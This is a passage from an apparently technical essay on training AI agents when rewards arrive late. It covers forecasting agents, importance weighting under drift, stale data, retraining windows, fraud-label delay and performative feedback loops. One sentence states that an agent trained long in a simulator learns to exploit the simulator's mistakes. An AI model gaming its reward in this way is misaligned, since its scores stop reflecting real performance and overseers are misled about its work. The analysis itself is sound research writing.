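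### One day from forecast to update

Han and colleagues run the full cycle once a day in FutureWorld, their environment for forecasting agents.

1. At 20:00 the agent receives 500 yes-or-no questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F. It makes four attempts at each, searches the web at least once per attempt and ends with a probability. The system stores every search, result and forecast.
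2. At 20:30 the next evening, the system fetches the answers, using a separate program for each type of source.
3. It fills in the rewards. If the agent gave probability $p$, and $z$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the reward is $-(p-z)^2$. A forecast of 80% earns −0.04 if the event happens and −0.64 if it doesn't. An answer with no valid probability earns −1.
4. The trainer replays the stored trajectories and compares the four attempts at each question. It adjusts the probabilities of the agent's own searches and answers, but not of the search results, which the agent didn't write.
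5. The updated agent makes the next evening's forecasts.

Each evening's forecasts start half an hour before the answers to the previous day's forecasts come in, so the trainer always updates an agent one daily round newer than the one that made those forecasts.

Han and colleagues trained three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days. They then tested all nine daily versions of each model on the same 500 questions on the same day, so that differences in question difficulty would not affect the comparison. Accuracy generally rose from version to version, while squared error and calibration error (the gap between stated probabilities and how often events happen) fell. A five-day test added multiple-choice and numerical questions, which the agents had not trained on. Every trained model beat its untrained version, and in some cases a trained model beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

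Eight days of training shows that the store-and-replay machinery works, but it is too short to say much about drift.

The system tries once, at the scheduled time, to retrieve the answer to each question, and discards the question if it finds none. Over five days, this excluded an average of 35.65% of questions. The agent can't use this rule to avoid a bad score, but it gets less practice on questions that involve slow sources or postponed events, because these are discarded more often. Han and colleagues acknowledge the waste and leave longer delays to future work, though their daily benchmark already waits two days to catch more answers.

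### Training on the past with the future hidden

Trainers can avoid the wait by using events that have already resolved and hiding everything published after the date of the forecast. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and later added 100,000 computer-generated ones. For each market question, they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model only news headlines from before that date. The model saw the questions in date order, and only once, because a second pass taught it to remember the answers.

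*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 5,120 questions with forecast dates from 1 July 2024 to 30 January 2025. A second model, which stayed fixed during training, read later news and decided what had happened. All test forecasts were dated 1 February 2025 or later.

| Trained model and test | Squared error before | After | Calibration error before | After |
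|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, 1,265 Polymarket questions | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.089 | 0.062 |
| 32 billion, 500 generated questions | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.173 | 0.060 |
| 32 billion, 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.218 | 0.104 |

Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, and the 32-billion-parameter model was barely better than that before training. After training, it also outperformed a model seven times its size, which scored 0.211 on the Metaculus questions. The "after" figures in the first row combine seven forecasts per question, which probably helped a little. They are better than the score for OpenAI's o1 (0.202) but worse than the score for the market price (0.151).

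The 2025 experiments also exposed a problem with the usual update when outcomes are partly luck. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the agent tries forecasts of 90% and 100%. The 100% forecast scores 0.01 better if the event happens and 0.19 worse if it doesn't, so on average it scores 0.01 worse, as it should. But in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size. The 100% forecast then gets +1 nine times out of ten and −1 the other time, so training favours certainty. Turtel and colleagues found that 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% with the division, and 7.9% without it. The division is also risky for a seller with many gains of 10 and a rare loss of 90.

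Neither FutureWorld nor the masked designs test a delay of months. Masking removes the delay, since the trainer has every outcome before training starts. In *Future-as-Label*, the training forecasts ran from July to January, and the last came two days before the first test forecast. On 1 February, a live system with a six-month delay would have had outcomes only for July's forecasts. Some of the January questions may not have resolved by then, since the horizons ran to several weeks. Researchers could easily remove the last six months of training questions and measure how much accuracy the model loses, which would be more informative about long delays than another round of either design.

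Masking also suits forecasting better than lending, because any number of new forecasts can be scored against one past event, while a past order shows only what happened under the terms the customer received.

### Keeping the data close to the agent

Cursor gets feedback within an hour and uses it to keep its training data nearly *on-policy* (produced by the same version of the model that is being trained). In each five-hour cycle, Jackson and colleagues collect billions of tokens from users' work with the current model, update its weights and run the updated model through their test suites before releasing it.

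The company keeps the cycle short because older data would make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. The reward is already so noisy that training needs large batches even with fresh data. In live comparisons, the persistence of the agent's edits rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The company expects the cycle to slow down as agents work for hours without checking in, but it also expects clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished piece of work.

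Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, go further and use each batch for exactly one update, so the data are never older than the policy. Their 14-billion-parameter agent topped the public leaderboard for AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, scoring 86.9 on the standard test. The method needs many fresh attempts. If an agent solves a task 5% of the time, the chance that a group of attempts contains both a success and a failure is only 34% with eight attempts and 81% with 32. A simulator can supply 32 attempts, but the seller gets one per customer and waits 60 days for the result.

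### Why importance weighting corrects only policy lag

The seller therefore has to learn from orders that an older agent handled. The standard way to correct for the difference between the two versions of the agent is importance weighting, which the seller can also use to correct for random approvals.

The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is a product of factors from the agent and factors from the world:

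$$P(\tau) = \underbrace{\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)}_{\text{agent}}\;\times\;\underbrace{P(s_1)\prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}_{\text{world}}.$$

If only the agent has changed, the world's factors are the same before and after, and they cancel when we divide the new probability by the old one:

$$w(\tau) = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The trainer can calculate this ratio exactly, since both policies are versions of its own model. If the world has changed too, the correct ratio also contains

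$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(s_1)}{P_{\text{old}}(s_1)}\prod_t \frac{P_{\text{new}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}{P_{\text{old}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)},$$

and the trainer can't calculate that, because the outcomes that would reveal the new probabilities haven't arrived.

For a single decision, the average of the weighted rewards from $D$ days ago works out as

$$\sum_x P_{t-D}(x)\sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid x)}\,E_{t-D}[R \mid x, a] = V_{t-D}(\pi_{\text{new}}).$$

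The result no longer depends on the old policy, but it is still the value of today's agent in the world of $D$ days ago.

Suppose the old agent offered lenient terms 80% of the time and today's agent offers them 50% of the time. A lenient order gets a weight of $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ and a strict one $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$. With the calm profits of 5.0 and 4.8, the estimate is

$$0.8 \times 0.625 \times 5.0 + 0.2 \times 2.5 \times 4.8 = 4.9,$$

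which is exactly what today's agent would have earned in the calm period. During the attack it earns

$$0.5 \times (-2.0) + 0.5 \times 4.2 = 1.1.$$

More data doesn't help. With 60,000 calm orders, the estimate is 4.9, plus or minus about 0.15, so the seller is very confident of a figure that is wrong by 3.8. The weighted update still favours lenient terms because they were better when customers placed those orders.

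*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) makes the same point about standard estimators in general. They estimate how well a policy would have performed in the past, so they are valid as predictions only if the world doesn't change.

The seller can estimate one part of the missing ratio early because it sees new orders as they arrive. It can estimate how the mix of situations has changed and weight the old orders for that as well. This corrects for covariate drift, provided the old data include every kind of order that now comes in. Concept drift changes the outcome factor, and reweighting old orders cannot reveal that change.

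The seller could instead extrapolate from past results. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, estimate how a policy would have performed at successive times in the past and use the pattern to predict its future performance. They assume that the way the world changes is itself fixed. Their method could predict a steady rise in the default rate, but not an attack that starts on day 100 and resembles nothing in the record. Extrapolation also magnifies noise. If the seller fits a straight line to 60 days of results and extends it 60 days to the present, the standard error is about five times that of a plain average of the same results.

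### Stale data in asynchronous training

Most recent work on stale data concerns *asynchronous training*, in which some machines keep generating trajectories while others update the weights. This saves time because fast tasks don't have to wait for slow ones, but it causes policy lag.

The damage from lag depends heavily on the method. In *Stale but Stable* (2026), one method held a benchmark score near 0.30 with a lag of one update, but with a lag of eight it peaked near 0.34 and then fell to about 0.14. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) describes a method that trained a 30-billion-parameter agent with a Python tool at a lag of about eight. After the same number of attempts, the agent scored 6.8 points higher than one trained with the usual group comparison at a lag of about one. The methods and tasks differ, so the results don't conflict, but they make any general limit on lag look doubtful. Evolution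 strategies, which test many slightly altered copies of the weights and move towards those that score well, may tolerate lag better still. *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that asynchronous training hardly harms their results on long agent tasks.

*DORA* (2026) shows how comparing pass rates across versions of an agent can overstate the harm from using old responses. In a log of 365,120 responses, those from the current version passed 58.9% of the time and those one version old passed 55.6%. Hard tasks contribute to this gap because they take longer, so the agent is more likely to be updated before they finish. The agent was improving by only 0.113% per step, so even the maximum lag of three steps could explain a difference of no more than about 0.34%. A seller who compares early results with late ones can make the same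 mistake, because cases that take longer to resolve are often different from the start.

These experiments varied the age of the policy but kept the world the same. They suggest that the seller can manage its policy lag. If the seller made one large update a week, the agent would be eight or nine versions ahead of its data after 60 days. That is close to the lag that FlashREINFORCE handled, although the rewards would still be 60 days old.

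Importance weights can become very large on long trajectories. If the new agent is 10% more likely than the old one to take each of 64 steps, the trajectory's weight, which is the product of the 64 probability ratios, is about 450, and that one trajectory can dominate a whole batch. Trainers therefore limit the ratios, which keeps the update stable but means that it no longer fully corrects for the lag.

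### Step-level credit and old critics

A trainer can also estimate which steps in a long trajectory deserve credit for the final outcome. Many methods use a *critic*, a second model that predicts the eventual reward after each step. A step gets credit if the prediction rises after it.

Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested how well ordinary critics rank an agent's possible next actions. They stopped the agent partway through a task, sampled several actions, and continued the task to the end several times from each one to see which were better. The critics ranked actions fairly well near the end of a task, but their rankings were close to chance for decisions far from the outcome.

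The team then trained its critic to predict the probability $p_t$ of eventual success as well. With $p_T$ set to the actual outcome (1 or 0), the credit for step $t$ is

$$A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1} \lambda^l\,(p_{t+l+1} - p_{t+l}),$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much later changes count. The trainer adds this to the usual credit, with less weight when the critic's predictions are poor. Success rates rose by up to 4.1 percentage points across five benchmarks.

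The choice of $\lambda$ also affects how long the trainer must wait to assign credit. At $\lambda = 1$ the sum equals $p_T - p_t$, the real outcome minus the prediction before the step, so the trainer has to wait for the outcome. At $\lambda = 0$ the credit for every step except the last comes from the critic alone and is available immediately, even when outcomes take 60 days. However, the critic learns its predictions from old outcomes, so this credit can be wrong after conditions change. Suppose the seller's critic learned from calm orders, and the agent chooses between the two terms evenly. The critic credits a lenient offer with 5.0 − 4.9, or +0.1. During the attack the correct figure is −2.0 − 1.1, or −3.1. Nothing in the agent's own trajectories corrects this error until day 160.

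The reliability weight doesn't solve this, because the trainer can measure reliability only on completed orders. Up to day 160, those are all calm orders, and the critic still does well on them.

Stored successes can also lead the trainer to reward behavior that suited earlier conditions. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more credit to steps that are similar in intent to those in successful trajectories, even if the wording differs. One version of the method uses a fixed set of successes from the initial policy, which gives a steadier signal when successes are rare. If the seller built such a set from the calm period, when the agent offered lenient terms 80% of the time, about 87% of the repaid orders in it would have lenient terms. During the attack, the trainer would keep rewarding lenient offers because they resemble old successes.

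### Choosing how much of the past to use

The simplest remedy is a *sliding window*, which keeps only the latest $W$ days of completed outcomes. *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* (2023) describes the tradeoff between the bias that old data introduce and the added variance from leaving them out.

For steady drift, the best window is easy to work out. Suppose the true gap between lenient and strict terms changes by $g$ per order each day, and one day's comparison of the two has variance $\sigma^2$. Results in the window are $D + W/2$ days old on average, so the expected squared error is

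$$g^2\left(D + \frac{W}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{W}.$$

In the slow drift described earlier, the default rate under lenient terms climbs by 0.01 percentage points a day, so $g$ is 0.01. With orders split evenly, $\sigma^2$ is about 1.2.

| Window | Average age of results | Error from age | Error from noise | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 63.5 days | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 14 days | 67 days | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.73 |
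| 30 days | 75 days | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| 90 days | 105 days | 1.05 | 0.12 | 1.06 |
| 180 days | 150 days | 1.50 | 0.08 | 1.50 |

The best window is about two weeks. Without the delay, the best window would be four weeks and the combined error would be 0.25. A long delay is therefore a reason to use a shorter window, but no window removes the 0.60 of error that comes from the delay.

*Fading weights* count recent results more and older ones gradually less. If the weights fall exponentially, an average age of seven days (on top of the delay) gives the same noise as a 14-day window, so the two methods are equivalent for steady drift. After a sudden change, fading reacts faster at first, because the newest day counts for about 14% of the faded average but only 7% of the window. However, fading never fully drops results from before the change, while a window drops them after 14 days. With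 either method, the trainer should date each result by when the agent acted, because an outcome that arrived yesterday may describe an order from two months ago.

Sudden attacks favour short windows for the seller. The average favours strict terms once attack orders make up about 3% of the window. With a one-year window, that takes 11 days after the first attack results arrive and costs about 71,000. After the attack has passed through the results, it takes nearly another year for lenient terms to look better again, which costs a further 71,000 at 200 a day. With a 30-day window each of those costs is about 6,000. The short window is noisier and would pick strict terms by mistake about 16% of the time in calm conditions, but that costs only some 12,000 a year. (These figures assume the precision of an even split, which a seller would hardly keep up during an attack.)

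A trainer could also keep old results selectively. Duan and colleagues did this with robots, favouring the experience that a change in physics had affected least. Their robots received a reward at every step, so the effects of the change showed quickly. But the seller wouldn't know which orders to keep until the new outcomes arrived.

### How often to retrain

Retraining on a schedule further delays what the agent learns from outcomes. If the seller retrains monthly, an average of 15 days pass between the first attack results and the next update, and this delay costs 93,000. Some teams instead retrain when an alarm detects drift. Amekoe and colleagues found at the French bank BPCE that updating the model with every label as it arrives was not the best approach.

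They compared *incremental* models, which learn from one case at a time, with *batch* models, which train on a stored block of data. The data covered about 6.5 million account numbers, around 0.1% of them fraudulent. The incremental models could learn from most frauds weeks before the batch models did. The team tuned the batch models on three months of data from late 2021 and tested all the models from January to August 2022. The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve, multiplied by 100. They measure how well a model finds frauds without raising many false alarms, and random guessing would score about 0.1.

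| Model | What it learned from | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental random forest | Each label as it arrived | 14.2 |
| Boosted trees, never retrained | The first three months | 19.9 |
| Boosted trees, retrained monthly | The latest month | 19.2 |
| Boosted trees, combined | The last three monthly models | 20.7 |
| Boosted trees, retrained monthly | The latest three months | 23.4 |

Retraining on one month of data did slightly worse than not retraining at all, while retraining on three months did 22% better than on one. The three-month model beat the fixed one in six of the eight months. A month contains only around 540 frauds, and having more examples seems to have mattered more than having fresh ones. Adding a drift detector cut one incremental model's score from 8.8 to 2.0. Amekoe and colleagues suspect that the detector responded mainly to the far more common genuine cases and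 discarded the parts of the model that had learned rare kinds of fraud.

The comparison can't show that instant updates are bad in themselves, because the incremental and batch models also use different learning methods. Among simple decision trees, the incremental version scored 8.8, better than a tree retrained on the latest month (8.0) but worse than one retrained on the latest three (11.9). On artificial data where both classes were common, the best batch models also matched or beat the best incremental ones at every delay tested. Defaults are far more common for the seller than frauds are for BPCE, so a month may well be enough.

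### Separate models for early and late labels

Fraud teams get labels from two sources. Investigators check the most suspicious cards each day, so their labels are fresh but unrepresentative. The complete set of labels arrives late. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues argue that learning from each source is a different problem, and that pooling the data solves neither well.

Let $F_t$ stand for the investigators' feedback from day $t$ and $D_{t-\delta}$ for all transactions from day $t-\delta$, whose labels become available $\delta$ days later. The team trains one classifier, $\mathcal{F}_t$, on the last $Q$ days of feedback, and another, $\mathcal{D}_t$, on the latest $M$ days of complete labels:

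$$\mathcal{F}_t = \text{train}(F_t, \dots, F_{t-(Q-1)}), \qquad \mathcal{D}_t = \text{train}(D_{t-\delta}, \dots, D_{t-(\delta+M-1)}).$$

The final score is an average of the two:

$$P(\text{fraud} \mid x) = \alpha\,P_{\mathcal{F}_t}(\text{fraud} \mid x) + (1-\alpha)\,P_{\mathcal{D}_t}(\text{fraud} \mid x), \qquad \alpha = 0.5.$$

Only transactions with a score close to one reach the investigators, so in practice both classifiers have to give a transaction a high score. Each classifier is a random forest of 100 trees. Each tree is trained on all the frauds and a random sample of genuine transactions, so that the genuine ones don't far outnumber the frauds.

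The team tested this on 21.8 million online purchases by European cardholders from 2013–14 and 54.8 million from 2014–15. About 0.2% were fraudulent. Investigators could check 100 cards a day, and complete labels arrived after a week ($\delta = 7$, $M = 8$, $Q = 15$).

| Training data | Fraudulent cards per 100 checked, 2013–14 | 2014–15 | AUC, 2014–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback and late labels, separate models | 35 | 37 | 0.94 |
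| Feedback only | 32 | 32 | 0.87 |
| All labels from the latest week (not possible in practice) | 25 | 30 | 0.96 |
| Feedback and late labels in one pool | 22 | 25 | 0.91 |
| Late labels only | 21 | 25 | 0.94 |

The same investigators found 12 or 13 more fraudulent cards a day when the team trained separate models on the checked cards and the late-labeled transactions than when it trained one model on both. In the combined data, more than a million late-labeled transactions outnumber those from the 700 or so checked cards. Separate models also did better when the team replaced the late-label classifier with a set of daily classifiers. Investigators then found 37 fraudulent cards a day instead of 24 in one comparison, and 39 instead of 26 in the other.

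The table also gives a rare direct measure of the effect of delay. The classifiers in the third and fifth rows trained on complete labels from about the same number of days, and the main difference is that one set of labels was a week older. The classifier trained on the older set caught four or five fewer fraudulent cards a day.

With a 15-day delay and 30 days of feedback, separate models found 38 fraudulent cards in each data set. The extra feedback made up for the longer wait. A classifier trained only on late labels found 24 in each, while one that the team never updated found 23 in the 2014–15 data and 20 in the other set. At that delay, regular retraining on late labels therefore helped very little in 2014–15. The team also joined non-consecutive months to create abrupt changes. After the join, the separate models lost 7.7% of their precision, and the classifier trained only on late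 labels lost 12.5%.

Importance weighting failed here as well, though for a different reason. The team gave less weight to transactions with a high chance of selection, to try to correct for how the system had selected the feedback. Precision fell from 32 to 25 or 26 cards. The system selects transactions because they look like fraud, so the correction gave the least weight to the most useful examples. The same correction worked when the team instead selected cases at random from purchases above €500.

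The seller could try this with its agent by having staff phone the customers behind its most suspicious orders, training one reward model on what they learn and another on completed orders, and averaging the two. I expect the biggest gains in decisions about which orders to refuse or check. The feedback classifier had the worst AUC in the table because it had little information about ordinary transactions, so the seller shouldn't use the model trained on the calls to set terms for ordinary customers. Equal weighting is only a starting point, although Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found that choosing the best $\alpha$ each day with hindsight hardly helped.

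### Remembering regimes and updating a simulator

If the seller deletes old results, it also loses what it learned from them about regimes that may return. It could instead store a policy for each regime it has seen and switch between them. Recognising a known regime takes little data. If a third of defaults are visible by day 20 and the seller starts by treating the known attack and the known calm as equally likely, about 385 lenient orders are enough on average to make the attack 100 times more likely than the calm. The seller could notice the attack about as quickly without stored policies, but having them saves the time needed to relearn finer rules, such as which addresses or products the fraudsters prefer.

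An agent that reuses stored policies can match new conditions to the wrong one. If a new kind of attack pushed the default rate above 10% under both sets of terms, both would lose money, but a seller with only the calm and attack policies would still have to choose one of them. Keeping a separate model for each regime also works less well than pooling the data when each regime supplies few examples. At BPCE, combining the last three monthly models scored 20.7, against 23.4 for one model trained on all three months together.

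With a simulator, the seller can keep the old orders but replace their outcomes. The seller fits a model of customers to past orders, raises the default rates to match the latest results, and has the current agent handle the old orders again. Because the current agent makes the new decisions, there is no policy lag. Reward staleness also falls, as far as the new default rates are right. On day 20, after one day of results with 500 lenient orders, the seller would estimate the attack's default rate at 12%, with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. After a week of results, the standard error would be 1.0 percentage point. That is precise enough to choose between lenient and strict terms, but not to estimate a separate default rate for every type of customer.

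The seller would therefore update a few numbers in the simulator and assume everything else about its customers had stayed the same. Jackson and colleagues say the user is the hardest part of Cursor's world to simulate, much harder than the computer, and the seller's simulator would consist almost entirely of users. An agent that trains for long enough will also learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. A short run in the simulator, followed by a check against the first real outcomes from the new regime, is safer than a long one.

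## Separating outside change from change the agent causes

The agent may have caused part of the change in customers' behavior. Lenient terms attract people who don't intend to pay, so an agent that offers them widely can set off a fraud attack, tighten its terms when the losses arrive, and set off another attack when it relaxes them. A seller who refits a simulator to the latest payment defaults assumes that customers changed for reasons unrelated to the agent.

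### How people respond to a policy

Fraudsters respond most directly to a detection system. Tax and colleagues distinguish adversarial drift, which is meant to beat the system, from natural drift, which has other causes. Adversarial drift tends to be gradual because fraudsters shift from attacks that fail to ones that work, whereas changes to a company's own website tend to be sudden because new code goes live all at once. Speed is only a weak clue to the cause, though, since companies often try new code on a fraction of users first. Tax and colleagues also say that researchers have little insight into how fraudsters adapt.

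Borrowers adapt to lending rules. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) simulates loan applicants who alter features such as their number of open credit lines. Each applicant changes a feature in proportion to its weight in the lender's model, while the chance of repayment stays the same. Those features then predict repayment less well, which is concept drift. A lending rule can also change whether people repay. If a bank charges a high interest rate because it predicts a default, the rate makes default more likely.

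Ordinary customers respond too, like the restaurants in Bansal and colleagues' simulation that order less after short deliveries.

### The stable point and the optimal point

Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that result from deploying model $\theta$, and $\ell$ for the loss on one case. The *performative risk* is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

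$$PR(\theta) = E_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk. A *performatively stable* model is the best fit to the data it produces:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_\theta E_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

Retraining a stable model returns the same model, even if a different one would have led to better data.

Suppose nothing outside the seller's business changes, and fraudsters arrive in proportion to the share $q$ of orders that get lenient terms. At $q=0$ conditions are calm, and at $q=1$ there is a full attack. In between, a lenient order earns $5-7q$ and a strict one $4.8-0.6q$. The two are equal when $q$ is 0.2/6.4, or about 3%. This is the stable point, because the outcomes there give the seller no reason to change the mix. Average profit per order is

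$$q(5-7q) + (1-q)(4.8-0.6q) = 4.8 - 0.4q - 6.4q^2,$$

which is highest at $q=0$. The seller should never offer lenient terms, although at $q=0$ a single lenient order would earn 0.2 more than a strict one. Staying at the stable point would cost only 19 a day. The danger is that retraining may never settle there.

### Why retraining on late outcomes swings

Suppose the agent starts with strict terms for nearly everyone and tries lenient terms on just enough orders to compare the two. The outcomes favour lenient terms, so the agent gives them to everyone. Fraudsters arrive at once, but the seller learns of the losses 60 days later. The agent then returns to strict terms and the attack stops, but results from the attack keep arriving for another 60 days. After that, the agent sees results from the calm period and loosens its terms again. The share $q$ swings between 0 and 1, and the seller averages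 $(4.8-2.0)/2 = 1.4$ per order.

An agent that follows late outcomes also averages 1.4 when outside attacks come and go every 60 days. In both cases, the record is the same 60 days of strict terms earning 4.8, then 60 days of lenient terms losing 2.0. But the same change of policy has different effects in the two cases. The last column below assumes that fraudsters react within a day.

| Policy | Profit per order, outside attacks | Profit per order, attacks drawn by lenient terms |
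|---|---|---|
| Follow outcomes 60 days late | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Follow outcomes one day late | 4.55 | 1.4 |
| Always strict | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Always lenient | 1.5 | −2.0 |
| Do the opposite of what 60-day-old outcomes favour | 4.6 | 4.8 if it starts strict, −2.0 if it starts lenient |

Getting outcomes sooner nearly solves the problem when attacks arise independently of the agent. But if the agent's own behavior attracts the attacks, that behavior will still swing back and forth, every day instead of every two months.

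Smaller moves do help. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is curved enough compared with how strongly the data respond to the model. With a linear loss, it can fail to converge however weak the response. The seller's estimated profit is linear in the share it chooses, which is why the agent jumps from one extreme to the other. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that a penalty on large predictions can control even strong feedback. If the seller's trainer subtracts $6.4q^2$ from the estimated gain, the next share is

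$$q_{t+1} = \frac{0.2 - 6.4\,q_t}{12.8},$$

or zero if that is negative. Near the settling point of about 1%, each round halves the remaining distance. The penalty works well here partly by luck, because the best share happens to be zero.

A trainer who updates every day has to take much smaller steps when outcomes are late. Suppose the share moves each day by $\eta$ times the profit gap seen in the latest outcomes:

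$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(0.2 - 6.4\,q_{t-60}).$$

Small disturbances die out only if $\eta$ is below about 0.004. If outcomes arrived the same day, the limit would be 0.31, about 77 times higher. The delay lowers the limit because the agent makes another 60 corrections before it sees the effect of the first.

### When the world responds gradually

People may take weeks to react to a new policy. In Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, the new data $d_t$ depend on both the current model and the previous data:

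$$d_t = \text{Tr}(d_{t-1};\theta_t).$$

In one version, several groups hear about a new rule at different times, so some people are still reacting to a model the company has already replaced.

This memory can make retraining unstable. In an example with a single number to predict, the next outcome is $1 + \varepsilon d + \varepsilon\theta$, where $d$ is the last outcome and $\theta$ is the prediction. Each retraining multiplies the gap between successive predictions by $2\varepsilon$, so at $\varepsilon = 0.6$ the gap grows by 20% each round. Without the memory term $\varepsilon d$, the predictions would settle at the same $\varepsilon$.

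A trainer can retrain every round or keep each model in place until the data settle. Brown and colleagues prove that both approaches converge if the data respond weakly enough to the model. The guaranteed bound on the number of rounds is worse for waiting, but waiting can need fewer retrainings, which matters when training is expensive. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to agents, with a method that waits and then trains on samples from several deployments.

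A gradual response makes short trials misleading. Suppose the seller moves everyone to lenient terms, and fraud closes 1% of the gap to its new level each day. For three days, lenient terms earn more than strict ones. By day 60, lenient terms earn 1.8 per order, while strict terms would earn 4.5.

### Why the record alone doesn't show the cause

If nothing outside is changing, a company can measure its own influence from two rounds of retraining. Hardt considers an average outcome of $s + \beta f$, where $f$ is the deployed prediction, $\beta$ is the strength of the feedback and $s$ is the part that doesn't depend on the model. Without a penalty, retraining gives $f_{t+1} = s + \beta f_t$, so

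$$\beta = \frac{f_{t+2}-f_{t+1}}{f_{t+1}-f_t}.$$

Suppose a lender's successive models predict default rates of 4%, 8% and 10%. If the predictions influence defaults, $\beta$ is 0.5, $s$ is 6%, and predictions will settle at 12%. But the lender would get the same three predictions if its model had no influence and the default rate had risen to 8% and then 10% for outside reasons. Charging less interest could reduce defaults under the first explanation but would only lose money under the second. Hardt shows that when $s$ and $\beta$ can both change over time, a single series of predictions can't isolate the feedback without further assumptions.

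Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, put both causes into one model:

$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t.$$

The outside part, $P_t$, doesn't respond to the deployed model. When it is large, feedback is less likely to destabilise retraining, but the stable point may move more. Lee and Zrnic bound the extra loss from retraining, compared with using the stable model at every moment, by a term that grows with the total distance the stable point moves. Their analysis assumes that the data from each deployment arrives before the next retraining. A seller whose outcomes take 60 days to arrive could meet that condition only by keeping each policy in place for at least 60 days.

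### Changing the policy on purpose

To find out whether its terms are attracting the fraud, the seller has to vary them in a way that doesn't follow the outside cycle. Giving lenient terms to a random 1% of customers doesn't show this, because so few lenient orders attract hardly any fraud. In that experiment, lenient terms earn 0.14 more per order, but a seller who then switched everyone to them would lose 2.0 per order. Randomly approving refused orders has the same limitation, since it measures what happens to one more order under the current policy.

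A *holdout group*, which the seller keeps on fixed terms while the agent sets terms for everyone else, can also mislead. If the agent's terms attract fraudsters who attack the whole shop, defaults rise in the holdout too, and the seller may blame an outside attack. This is a *spillover*, in which the treatment of one group affects the results of another. A holdout is useful only if it is separate enough that responses to the agent don't affect it.

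A *staggered roll-out* makes it easier to tell outside change from change the agent causes. Suppose the seller introduces lenient terms in one country on day 0, in a second on day 30 and in a third on day 60. An outside attack on all three countries would raise defaults among orders placed from the same date everywhere, while fraud attracted by the terms would start on a different date in each country. The seller would not see the first results of the lenient terms in the third country until day 120.

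Fraudsters who move between countries weaken this test. Suppose two countries are the same size, and a fixed number of fraudsters, enough for a full attack on one country, go wherever terms are lenient. If one country has lenient terms and the other strict, the seller earns −2.0 per order in the lenient country and 4.8 in the strict one. If both countries had the same terms, the fraud would spread across both, and the seller would earn 1.5 per order with lenient terms or 4.5 with strict ones. Comparing the two countries correctly shows that strict terms are better, but it more than doubles their advantage, from 3.0 to 6.8 per order.

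If no part of the business is separate, the seller can vary the policy for everyone over time. Suppose it randomly sets each day's share of lenient orders to either 10% or 30%. If the fraud responds to the policy, 5.7% of lenient orders default on low-share days and 7.1% on high-share days. An outside attack affects both kinds of day equally on average. Detecting the difference by the two-standard-error test would take about 16 days at each level and cost about 13,000 more than using strict terms throughout. The last results would arrive 60 days later.

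Changing the share daily works only if fraudsters come and go within a day. If they take weeks to react, the seller needs to keep each share in place for weeks, and outside conditions may change in the meantime. If outside conditions change faster than the fraudsters react, no period length works well.

Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) ran into this limit in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, when they built a test for drift that a model causes. Ordinary drift detectors can detect a change but can't identify its source. For some cases, the new test assigns decisions by group instead of using the model, then swaps the groups' decisions after a fixed period. It checks whether each kind of case becomes more or less common depending on the decision it gets. In simulations, longer periods made the feedback easier to detect, but detection fell sharply when sudden outside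 changes came more often than the swaps. When there was no feedback, the test raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs.

The team also added simulated feedback to real data sets. The test worked almost perfectly on loan data except when the feedback was very weak, but it failed on card data in which only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent. The test needs the true labels, so the seller would get the result 60 days late. It also requires deliberately wrong decisions, and Gower-Winter and colleagues warn that another method is necessary where such mistakes would be unethical.

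### Whether late rewards teach an agent to steer

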